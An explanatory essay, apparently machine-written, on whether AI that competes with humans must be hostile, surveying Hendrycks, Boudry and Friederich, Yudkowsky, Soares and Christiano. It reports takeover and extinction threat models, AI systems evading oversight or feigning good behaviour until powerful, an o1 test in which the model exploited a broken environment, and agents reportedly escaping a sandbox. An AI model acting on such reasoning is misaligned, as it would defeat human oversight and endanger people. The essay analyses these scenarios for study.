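# Must an AI that competes with humans be hostile to them?

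## What competition with an AI means, and how it differs from hostility

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do work that people do for a living, and they use chips, electricity and land that have other uses. AI safety researchers and philosophers disagree about whether an AI that competes with humans must also become hostile to them. Some expect a more capable rival to fight humanity or crowd it out. Others point out that rivals often share resources, trade with one another or ignore one another, and that a powerful system could do great damage without being hostile to anyone. They disagree partly over facts about ecology, economics and machines, and partly because they use one word, usually "conflict", for several different things.

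Electricity is a plain example of competition between AI and people. Northern Virginia has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. In CNA's *Why are data centres fuelling tensions in Northern Virginia*, resident John Steinbach complains that they compete with the community for energy, especially in winter, and reports a monthly bill $100 higher than any before. One bill proves little, but Cornell University researchers estimated that data centres raised wholesale power prices around Dallas and Fort Worth by nearly 17% in 2025, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income*.

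Servers that run AI compete with households for electricity, because a kilowatt-hour that runs a server cannot also heat a house. Some households are worse off for it, but no AI is attacking them. The companies that own the servers buy the power, and a smelter that bought as much would raise prices in the same way. To attack, an AI would need goals of its own that the electricity served, and people would have to stand in the way of those goals. It would also have to foresee how people might respond, have the means to hurt them, and judge attacking better than buying, bargaining, waiting or going elsewhere. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, Salib and Goldstein (2026) reduce the dangerous features of the AI itself to three, none of which comes from competing for a resource: goals that conflict with human ones, the ability to reason strategically, and at least moderate power.

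### Competition, conflict, hostility and harm

Two parties compete when what one uses or wins is no longer available to the other. They can compete even when they want the same outcome. For example, two surgeons may both need the only free operating room, though each wants all the patients to recover and the one who waits an hour loses nothing important.

Goals conflict when no outcome can fully satisfy both. For example, a father wants his grown daughter to be a doctor, and she wants to be a musician. They are not competing for anything, and they may stay on excellent terms.

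Hostility means acting in order to harm, disable or subdue another party. A drunk who swings at a passer-by and misses is hostile, even though they had no earlier quarrel, nothing was at stake between them and nobody got hurt. Hostility always creates a conflict of goals, because the target doesn't want to be attacked, but it doesn't have to grow out of one. Harm is damage to a party's interests, whatever the cause. A grandson who brings influenza to a family dinner may do more harm than the drunk without being hostile to anyone.

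In practice the four mix. A new supermarket that competes with the corner shop may ruin it, which is harm through competition without hostility. Hostility without ill will causes the most confusion. The definition covers harm as a means as well as harm as an end, so a burglar who ties up a night watchman is hostile even if he has nothing against the man and wants only the safe. An AI that disabled its operators so that it could keep running would be hostile in the same sense. Salib and Goldstein stress that the danger they describe does not depend on an AI being conscious, being evil or hating anyone. The reply that "a machine would have no reason to hate us" therefore does not rule out this kind of hostility.

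Conflicting goals do not necessarily lead to violence. The philosopher Simon Goldstein defines war as large-scale, violent and sustained conflict in pursuit of a goal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, he points out that most conflicts never get that far because fighting uses up resources that both sides would rather keep.

### Zero-sum and positive-sum dealings

An interaction is zero-sum when one side's gain is always the other's loss, as when two heirs divide a fixed sum of money. It is positive-sum when both sides can gain. A baker with spare bread and a farmer with spare milk both gain by swapping, because each gets something worth more to them than what they give up. Salib and Goldstein classify legal rights for AI systems this way. They consider a right against shutdown roughly zero-sum, because whatever it gives the AI it takes from the owner. A contract in which people provide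 computing power and an AI provides a cancer cure is positive-sum. Fighting usually leaves the two sides with less in total than they started with.

Competition over one thing does not make a whole relationship zero-sum. In any given winter, the supply of electricity is close to fixed, and technology companies can "outbid grandma for power in the short run", as Abe Silverman put it in the Los Angeles Times' *As electricity costs rise, everyone wants data centers to pick up their tab* (2026). Over ten years, utilities can build more power stations, and the grandmother may gain from what the AI produces, though she may not. A relationship is positive-sum if some division would leave everyone better off, but the parties may not reach that division.

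### Misalignment and instrumental convergence

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers or users do not want. Salib and Goldstein use "goal" to mean only that a system's actions tend to bring about certain states of the world rather than others, without any claim about feelings.

A modern AI acquires such goals through training, rather than from a list of commands written by its developers. The system tries things, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This can go wrong when the reward is a poor stand-in for what the designers wanted. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, designers rewarded an AI for hitting objects along the course, and it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few repeatedly, instead of finishing the race. Training can also go wrong when the reward is sound. Researchers trained another AI to gather apples in a simple game world full of monsters,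 where picking up shields made sense. When they moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields.

A stray goal might make an AI a rival to humans through instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. A system built to prove theorems and a system built to sell shoes would both do better with more computing power, and neither could pursue its goal after being switched off. Goldstein, who takes the idea from Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, concludes that the pursuit of power, autonomy and resources will bring AI systems into conflict with humans whatever their particular goals. In the law article, Salib and Goldstein go further and argue that the problem would remain even if developers could give an AI exactly the final goal they chose. They add that misalignment is not strictly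 necessary for conflict, since two groups of people with opposed interests could each own a perfectly obedient AI, and the two AIs would then work against each other.

If the claim is right, it explains why an AI would want things that people have, but not how it would try to get them. Companies also benefit from having more money and staying in business, yet most make their money by selling things, partly because robbery is too risky. Whether an attack is worth the risk depends on what the other side can do and is likely to do. Game theory is the study of such choices.

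### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. Suppose two armed neighbours, A and B, must each choose whether to hold back or attack without knowing the other's choice. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

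| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If B attacks, A gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is better for A either way, and the same reasoning applies to B. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to attack, which gives them 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

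In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, a player who attacks alone gets less than it would from peace. Here the payoff for attacking alone is 2 instead of 5, and the other payoffs are unchanged.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A attacks** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best to hold back if B holds back, and to attack if B attacks. Mutual peace and mutual attack are both Nash equilibria, and which one results depends on what each side expects the other to do. If A puts the probability of B holding back at *p*, A's average payoff is 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from attacking, so holding back is better only when *p* is above one half. If the payoff from a lone attack were 2.9, A would need to be about 91% sure that B would hold back. If it were more than 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

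What could keep the peace depends on which game the parties are in. In the assurance game, good information from inspections or a long record of restraint may be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, such information is useless because each side attacks even when it is certain the other will not. Peace then requires someone to change the payoffs, or the players to meet repeatedly with something to lose next time. Salib and Goldstein model humans and AI systems under present law as a prisoner's dilemma, though they allow that an assurance game might also fit, or a game of chicken, in which mutual attack is the worst outcome for both. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these to escape. That is a sensible reason when testing a remedy, but weaker evidence that humans would in fact face a prisoner's dilemma.

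Neither table includes a number for dislike. A player attacks to gain something or to avoid being left defenceless, so hostility as a means can arise even between parties who would both have preferred peace.

### How much power the AI has

Both tables assume that each side can hurt the other. With AI, either side may be unable to hurt the other, so Salib and Goldstein divide AI systems into three classes. People can reliably control low-power systems, however far the systems' goals diverge from their own. The article puts existing AI in this class and gives GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as the example because its owner can turn it off at once. Newer systems take more work to control. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, screens every action of the AI agents on its main internal platform, and that in August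 2026 the screen blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions.

Moderate-power systems have roughly human abilities, give or take a wide margin. They could win or lose a fight with humanity, so whether to fight is a hard decision for them. Such a system need not match people at everything, because software can copy itself and work around the clock. A single very capable agent, a swarm of identical copies, or a union or corporation of different systems all count as possible belligerents for Goldstein. Treating all of these as one player called "AI", facing one player called "humanity", keeps the models simple but leaves out the possibility that some AI systems would side with some people against others.

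High-power systems could defeat humanity with trivial losses and risk. Goldstein says strategic models of conflict apply to them no more than to people who step on ant-hills. As the tables show, if B cannot hurt A, then A's payoffs no longer depend on what B chooses, so trust and deterrence no longer matter. All that matters is whether A has any reason to remove B or to spare it. Arguments that rest on the damage war would do to the AI therefore hold only for AI of roughly human power, whereas arguments about what an AI would want, or how it might use people, could also hold for more powerful AI. Intelligence alone does not make a system high-power, because a system far more intelligent than any human would still have something to lose by war if it gained from human work.

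### How far AI competes with people in late 2026

AI systems now compete with people for some kinds of work, intensely in a few fields and hardly at all in others. The competition is most intense in AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, presents an index of how much of the company's research and development its own models perform. By that estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "led" means the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises; Claude did none of the work without a human in the loop. AI has had more difficulty taking over other work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November test of six models on the research organisation's own office tasks, in which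 none met its standard for an employee. People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* reports that the bank attributes that many American corporate job cuts to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The article also cites an OECD survey in which employers who use AI were more than three times as likely to report adding staff as cutting it. Much of the effect may lie in jobs that firms never advertise. Mint's *AI impact on employment* describes an August report which found that layoffs in exposed industries followed the general trend while vacancies in information and professional services fell faster, though high interest rates could explain some of that fall. In nearly all of these cases, the AI is a tool that one firm or worker uses to compete with another. It earns no wage, and the savings go to whoever deploys it.

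Writers hold four main views on what happens when AI becomes a party in its own right. The first is that the more capable competitor eventually replaces the weaker one, as the ecological principle of competitive exclusion predicts for two species limited by the same resource in the same way. The second is that AI could destroy humanity without being hostile to it, while pursuing something else. The third, held by theorists of war, is that rivals normally prefer a bargain to a fight, although some of these theorists doubt that humans and AI systems could ensure that both sides kept to one. The fourth and most hopeful is that trade and a shared system of law would give both sides more to gain from peace than from attack. These views differ on whether humans and AI systems would depend on the same resources, whether people would remain useful to AI, what happens between parties of very unequal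 power, and how AI systems behave when they compete.

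## The view that a more capable competitor replaces the weaker one

In 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler compared machines to a rival species and predicted that machines would succeed humanity in ruling the earth. Later writers made the same prediction but gave different causes, and none of the causes, including Butler's, requires an AI that wants to hurt anyone. Butler blamed people's devotion to their machines, the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed to prices, and the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks pointed to natural selection among AI systems.

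### Butler, Moravec and Joy

In June 1863, Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the pen name Cellarius. He argued that people were building their own successors by making machines more powerful and better able to regulate themselves, and that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection shaped animals and plants. He did not expect the machines to fight. People would become to them "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably live better than before, because the machines would still need people to feed, repair and breed them. The only violence in the letter is Butler's own proposal that people destroy every machine immediately. He was at least half joking (he also imagines two steam engines having offspring), but his reason for expecting kindness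 was serious, and he saw that it would no longer hold if machines could reproduce without people.

Moravec's version reached a wide public through Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, whose essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quoted at length from Moravec's book *Robot*. The essay drew enough attention that Markoff (2000) reported on it in The New York Times. The quoted passage opens, "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors." Moravec's example is the land bridge that rose at Panama and joined the Americas. Within a few thousand years, he wrote, northern placental mammals had eliminated almost all the southern marsupials, though the fossil record complicates this account. In a completely free market, he argued, robotic industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, "incidentally" driving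 their price beyond human reach, and people would die because they could not afford to live.

The opening sentence on its own makes Moravec sound more certain than he was. He added that real markets are not completely free, and that governments could tax the robots' output and keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long time. The Futurist (1999) summed up the book as a forecast of a long, idyllic retirement for humans, though possibly with the status of pets or animals in a nature preserve. Moravec expected robots to take over eventually, but he did not regard that as a loss. In a 1995 interview archived by Elon University, he compared the robots to a new generation of children. Joy took the same forecast to mean that humans face extinction.

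Joy set Moravec's passage beside one by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. In Kaczynski's passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until switching the machines off would amount to suicide. The machines do not outbid people or seize power.

Moravec's analogy has a gap because evolution had already made the northern mammals feed and breed for themselves, whereas a robot could be better than people at everything and still want nothing for itself. Hendrycks tries to fill this gap by describing a process that would give AI systems self-interested drives even if nobody intended it.

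### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build safe ones, because the selfish agents will outcompete the safe ones.

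Hendrycks bases the first premise on three conditions formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires DNA. AI systems vary because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers modify old models and reuse designs and training data. Some spread faster because buyers adopt them and rivals imitate them. Hendrycks cites web browsers as a precedent. Chrome spread, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft now builds its own browser on the technology behind Chrome.

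The Price equation describes how such a population changes. When copies keep the trait of the original exactly, it reduces to

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄

where *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies a system leaves, and a bar marks an average. Suppose half of all AI assistants evade oversight (*z* = 1) and half do not (*z* = 0), and that firms make three copies of each evasive assistant and two of each of the others. The average *w* is 2.5 and the covariance is 0.25, so the evasive share rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%, in one generation. After ten generations it passes 98%. If firms preferred the compliant assistants by the same margin, the evasive share would fall below 2% instead. The equation gives the speed of the change once someone has supplied the numbers of copies, but it cannot tell which assistants firms will prefer.

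Hendrycks gives several reasons to think people will prefer the wrong AI systems. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will tend to earn more. Users may adopt a system that only appears useful. A system that daily operations depend on is inconvenient to switch off, so it survives when a simpler one does not. War could create even stronger pressure to use dangerous systems. Hendrycks imagines commanders who see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they use them, but a 100% chance of losing the war if only the enemy uses them. And because software can change many times an hour, AI might evolve as much in a year as living things do in millennia.

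His historical evidence is that developers have repeatedly given up transparency for performance. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. The deep-learning systems that replaced such programs acquire their abilities from data or practice, and engineers cannot inspect them in the same way. This is good evidence that competition can make AI less safe. It is weaker evidence that competition makes AI selfish, because deep learning won by working better, and its opacity was a side effect.

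### Why cooperation among animals might not extend to people

Animals often help one another. Vampire bats share blood with hungry group members, and worker ants never breed. Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms biologists use to explain such behaviour and doubts that most of them would protect humans.

Reciprocity works when the one who helps can expect something back, either directly or through a good reputation. Hendrycks grants that it might sustain cooperation between people and AI systems of roughly human ability. But he thinks far more capable systems would gain too little from people to cooperate with them, much as people gain too little from ravens. This argument depends on humans having almost nothing left to offer, which is as much an economic claim as a biological one.

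Kin selection favours helping relatives, because they are likely to carry the same genes. By Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads when *r* × *b* exceeds *c*, where *r* is the relatedness of the two animals, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the helper. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Between a human and an AI, *r* is effectively zero, so no benefit is large enough for kin selection to favour helping. Hendrycks remarks that people are much more closely related to cows than to any AI. Kinship among AI systems would, if anything, lead them to favour each other.

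Group selection, in which groups of cooperators beat groups of egoists, has the same drawback because it favors kindness within the group and aggression toward outsiders, as among chimpanzees. A group of AI systems would include people only if people made the group stronger.

A wiser AI might be more moral. Hendrycks says that relying on this requires believing that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that an AI that knew them would act on them. He doubts that anyone should stake humanity's future on all three being true. For instance, a utilitarian AI might conclude that replacing humans with happier digital minds would increase total pleasure.

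He has more hope for measures that people would have to build deliberately, such as better training incentives, an artificial conscience, regulation, and coalitions of AI systems that restrain any member trying to seize power. He also advises against giving AI systems rights for several decades, since rights would limit people's ability to influence which systems spread. Salib and Goldstein recommend nearly the opposite, giving AI systems contract rights to help keep the peace with humans.

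### Blind selection and breeding

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They point out that the conditions are a bare minimum and that populations that meet them can be more or less Darwinian. They take this idea from Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with many dimensions.

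AI development differs greatly from typical biological evolution on several of these dimensions. AI developers borrow freely from competitors, especially when models are open, while most animals inherit their traits from one or two parents. Engineers can also replace a whole design instead of changing it by small steps, as organisms usually do. Mutations arise without foresight, but engineers make many changes to software because they have some idea of what the changes will do.

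Boudry and Friederich argue that the most important dimension of selection is whether it is blind or directed. In the wild, an animal that looks after itself and seizes resources usually leaves more offspring. Under domestication, breeders decide which animals reproduce. They have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and an aggressive dog is likely to be killed or kept from breeding. Dogs satisfy all of Lewontin's conditions, yet selection has made many of them tamer. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions midway. He uses the broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, to show that natural selection applies to AI, and then predicts the results of the narrow, blind kind.

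Hendrycks anticipated part of this in an appendix, where he argues that people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices have the same effect as natural selection. He also expects training to miss some deception, because a clever system can behave well while its trainers are watching. Boudry and Friederich agree that an AI which already had selfish aims might hide them to pass selection, but reply that the argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. This is a fair answer to a purely evolutionary argument, but it does not address instrumental convergence, which they set aside at the start of their paper.

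They also insist that domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of which ones it copied.

Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that selection could well produce AI systems that sought dominance and resisted being switched off if those systems "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision, varying, and competing for computing time and money over many generations. Systems might go feral by accident or because someone arranged it. Boudry and Friederich cite a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which an army breeds the ultimate soldier by walling off a jungle full of robots and letting the winners control the factory that builds the next generation. They add that very intelligent systems would probably plan their own evolution instead of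 leaving it to blind selection. But an AI choosing its own successors would have no particular reason to choose tame ones.

### Whether markets reward tameness

A breeder who must compete with other breeders may not be free to choose gentle animals. Boudry and Friederich answer this objection with the history of aviation and nuclear power, two dangerous technologies that became safer in competitive industries. Passengers care about safety, so an airline with a bad record can lose its business. Regulation and liability law also encourage safety. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to understand than a reactor and has many more uses, and therefore many more ways to go wrong. But breeders produced tame animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, although their crops occasionally turned out poisonous.

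The airline comparison fits some AI products better than others. A passenger shares the risk of a crash with everyone else on board, but a firm that buys a ruthless negotiating agent may profit from it while other people are harmed. In *The Selfish Machine*, a plain-language version of the argument, Boudry (2025) also says that even hostile governments would not want AI systems that turn on their makers. This is a reason to expect AI systems to be loyal to their makers, but not to be gentle towards anyone else.

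In his April 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80% on the strength of verbal arguments, even though evolutionary biology and economics both have many formal models. Cowen wanted a formal model of the dispute that included two things. The first is that people will copy and recommend the systems that please them, at least early on, and few employers look for ruthless assistants. The second is the principal-agent contract, which economists use to study how an employer can get good work from someone whose effort is hard to observe. Cowen suggested that such contracts might get ideal work out of AI systems if the systems were indifferent to risk. This assumes, however, that an AI values the contract's payment and can bear a loss if it fails.

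A simple model shows what the two sides would need to measure. Suppose an evasive system's results would win it 1 + *a* copies for every copy of an honest one, but buyers detect the evasion with probability *d* and never copy a system they have caught. The evasive type then spreads only if (1 + *a*)(1 − *d*) is greater than 1, which means *d* must be less than *a*/(1 + *a*). With a 20% advantage, evasion dies out if buyers catch more than one case in six. If evasion doubles a system's success, they must catch more than half. Hendrycks in effect expects a large advantage and poor detection, while Boudry and Friederich expect buyers, testers and regulators to do better at detecting evasion, but neither paper estimates *a* or *d*.

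### Evolving AI systems in 2025 and 2026

In *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that AI systems may soon emerge whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, said in a statement from HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, that evolving AI systems would be particularly hard to control.

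Boudry replied in May 2026 with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette. He welcomed the distinction as close to his own and argued that AI is further from the ecosystem scenario than Müller and his colleagues suggest. He still takes the scenario seriously. Natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish creatures, he writes, whereas instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are related.

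The evolutionary methods that developers already use support his view. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which use repeated variation and selection to improve written instructions for language models, and AutoML-Zero, which evolved short programs that rediscovered basic ideas of machine learning. In nearly all such work, developers and benchmarks determine what survives. Companies likewise choose the training data, rewards and release dates of commercial models, and retire the models they no longer want.

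This is breeding, but there are reasons to doubt that the breeders have firm control. They select on behaviour they can observe, which Müller and his colleagues call "phenotypic" evaluation. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders had no better method until recently. Dogs, however, could not study their breeders, as an AI might. Steven Novella, writing in 2026 for The NESS, an American sceptics' society, points out that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves.

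AI systems have also begun to help design their successors. Boudry and Friederich pointed out that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by itself. Since then, Claude has come to lead a growing share of Anthropic's research and development, though still under human supervision.

AI systems can also be hard to confine. A reader who commented on Boudry's essay cited an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, moving their control servers between public services over a weekend. The reader regarded this as functional self-preservation and replication. The incident shows that a system in training or testing can escape the control of the people running it. But for the escaped agents to evolve, they would also have to leave altered descendants that competed for many generations, and the reader described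 nothing of that kind. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

### Whether "selfish" means hostile

Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that increase the spread of its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not it intends anything. This requires much less than the ordinary sense of the word, in which a selfish person knowingly puts their own interests first. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, defines selfish traits as those that expand the influence of AIs at the expense of humans. His examples include an AI that automates someone's job, one so charming that its users would protest at losing it, and one that helps to build a more capable but less understandable successor. None of these AIs acts in order to harm, disable or subdue anyone, so none is hostile, and the one that automates a job may not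 even have a concept of a human.

His example closest to hostility is an AI that pretends to behave well until it is powerful enough to pursue its real goals. Whether it then attacks depends on those goals and on who stands in its way.

Spreading well can even depend on being harmless. Boudry and Friederich observe that a cocker spaniel's genes could be described as cunningly manipulating people into copying them by producing floppy ears. This is technically correct, but the spaniel is no danger to people. Hendrycks himself says that selfishness does not entail seeking power or preserving oneself, since an agent may spread its information better by sharing resources with its offspring or dying for them.

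Later in his appendix, Hendrycks argues that AI systems by default have no reason to cooperate with humans, and so have reason to compete and conflict with them. But having no reason to help someone is not a reason to attack them. People mostly leave ravens alone, even though ravens are his own example of an animal with little to offer them. Gorillas have fared worse because, as Hendrycks explains, human needs conflict with theirs, even though most people have no wish to harm them.

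Selection sometimes favours violence. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. An AI lineage would face a similar pressure if people stopped it from copying itself and removing them was easier than getting around them. While humans control the copying, open aggression is likely to get a system deleted, so selection would favour tameness or concealment. If an AI were copying itself outside human control, the obstacle would be people trying to delete it. Even then, the usual result may be evasion rather than violence, as when bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics.

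Boudry draws some reassurance from parasites, which almost never wipe out their host populations, and from viruses, which often become less lethal over time. A parasite that destroys all its hosts dies with them. According to the German science news service idw, the evolutionary biologists Rainey and Hochberg imagine a similar dependence between people and AI, in which humans might supply energy and reproduction while AI handled information. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. An AI population that could run its own power stations and build its own chips would not need human hosts and could outlive them.

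## The view that AI could destroy humanity without hostility

An AI that no longer needed people might have no reason to attack them, but it could still kill them all by using up what they live on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are the best-known defenders of this view and argue for it to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument concerns a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at every kind of thinking, with goals unrelated to human welfare. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports that the book uses orangutans to make the point Hendrycks made with gorillas, that people clear the animals' forests for the land without wishing them any harm. Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AI systems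 care nothing for people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

### What an indifferent AI would do

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers an AI that is completely indifferent to humans and other living things. It would collect any resource that yielded more than collecting it used up, including the energy in plants and animals. Soares recalls, from an old calculation he had not rechecked, that burning the plants and animals on a square metre of land gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. The Sun holds vastly more energy, but that would not protect life on Earth, because the AI could take both, and taking the Sun's energy alone would freeze the planet.

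MIRI's *The Problem* adds that an AI could kill people as a side effect of building. It compares them to the crabgrass on a construction site, and suggests that waste heat from rapidly multiplying machines could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months. The heating is simple physics, but the timing depends on how fast industry can grow. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If the extra energy came from a source other than sunlight, such as nuclear fusion, nine doublings of today's use would warm the planet by at least 5°C, and twelve would warm it by about 35°C. To fit twelve doublings into six months, the machines would have to double their energy use about every two weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* questions forecasts of this kind, such as Ajeya Cotra's prediction of near-light-speed spacecraft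 or molecular machinery within a year or two, and calls for more thought about what building such things would take. Slower growth would give people more time to respond, but an indifferent AI would still have no reason to stop.

Soares and MIRI also give a reason for killing people that does involve hostility, though only as a means to an end. A humanity that has built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, and the first might find it easier to kill everyone than to watch them forever. In a review that shares the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the physician Mark Huntington (2026) describes the AI in the book as not actively hostile but certain to compete with humans for resources, and to win. This description fits the deaths from heat and lost sunlight, but not the killing of people to stop them from building a rival.

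### The sunlight calculation

Some supporters of faster AI development reply that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, works out what leaving it alone would cost. Sunlight spreads out over a sphere whose radius *d* is the distance from the Sun to Earth, about 150 billion metres. Earth, with a radius *R* of about 6.4 million metres, catches only the light that falls on a disc of its own size:

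π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R*/2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) but left a gap for Earth would give up about one part in 2.2 billion of the energy it could collect. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he does not give $77 to everyone who wants it.

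The $77 is a minimum. The Sun appears as a disc in Earth's sky, so a plain hole in a sphere built at Mercury's distance would have to be wide enough to show the whole disc. The hole would let out about one part in 73,000 of the Sun's output, and most of that light would miss Earth. For Arnault, the equivalent would be $2.3 million, though an AI could bring the loss back down by aiming the light with mirrors.

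Yudkowsky's point is that a low price does not give anyone a reason to buy, not that Arnault is mean. If Arnault gave $77 each to causes chosen at random, he would run out of money before he reached three billion of them, and there are far more possible causes than that. If an AI did want people alive, they would not need a large Sun. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Yudkowsky also denies that people could buy their sunlight with their labor, which is a question about comparative advantage.

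This argument assumes that at least one AI would want the whole Sun. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) says the Sun is attractive because it is only eight light-minutes away and contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. But an AI might be content with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky answers that if OpenAI built a system that escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Developers earn more from systems that persist with hard problems. His example of such persistence is a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a computer that, because of a fault in the test, had never started. The model searched the network, found an unprotected control program, and used it to start a new copy of the target that output the secret text the model was looking for.

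The test is good evidence of persistence, but weaker evidence that an AI would seek unlimited resources, since o1 needed nothing more once it had the secret text. Yudkowsky gives two further arguments that an AI would seek them. Training might give it a hundred different goals, and if more energy could always further even one of them slightly, the AI would keep seeking more. A lazy AI might also build a hard-working successor to save itself effort. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is based on an experiment.

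The comparison with Arnault also overlooks the difference between refusing to give and taking. Earth already receives its sunlight, so the AI would be taking it away. Few people who refuse to give a stranger $77 would kill one for that amount, because they care a little about strangers or fear the law. Yudkowsky's AI does neither, so the dispute depends on whether a misaligned AI would care about people even slightly.

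### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, addressed this question in a comment on Soares's post. He guessed that an AI would gain only about a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing humanity. He thought the main disadvantage of sparing people would be delay, because an AI that built as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and keeping Earth habitable might slow it down by roughly a month.

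A month's delay loses so little because the universe is so large. As it expands, galaxies move permanently out of reach. A spacecraft leaving today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies now up to about 16 billion light-years away, and each year of waiting shortens that distance by about one light-year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a year's delay loses about three parts in 16 billion of everything within reach, and a month's delay about one part in 60 billion. This estimate falls within Christiano's range, but it holds only for a patient AI that values distant galaxies as much as nearby ones.

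If keeping humans alive would use so few resources, even a faint preference for or against human survival matters more than the resources. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they do not believe in. He can think of many ways for an AI to care a little about the civilisation that made it. Another commenter suggests that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of existing creatures. It would not want to create humans, but it would avoid harming existing ones.

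Christiano still thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions. He considered complete indifference a less likely cause than war between AI systems, weaker systems killing people while struggling to take control, or an AI having some other use for Earth.

Soares replied that his post was only about an AI that did not care about humans at all. He had not thought much about exotic possibilities, and he did not rule out that humanity might survive in something like an alien zoo. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But he thought such an AI might build an improved copy of humanity, much as people who love nature might end the suffering of wild animals, and he would count that as killing the original.

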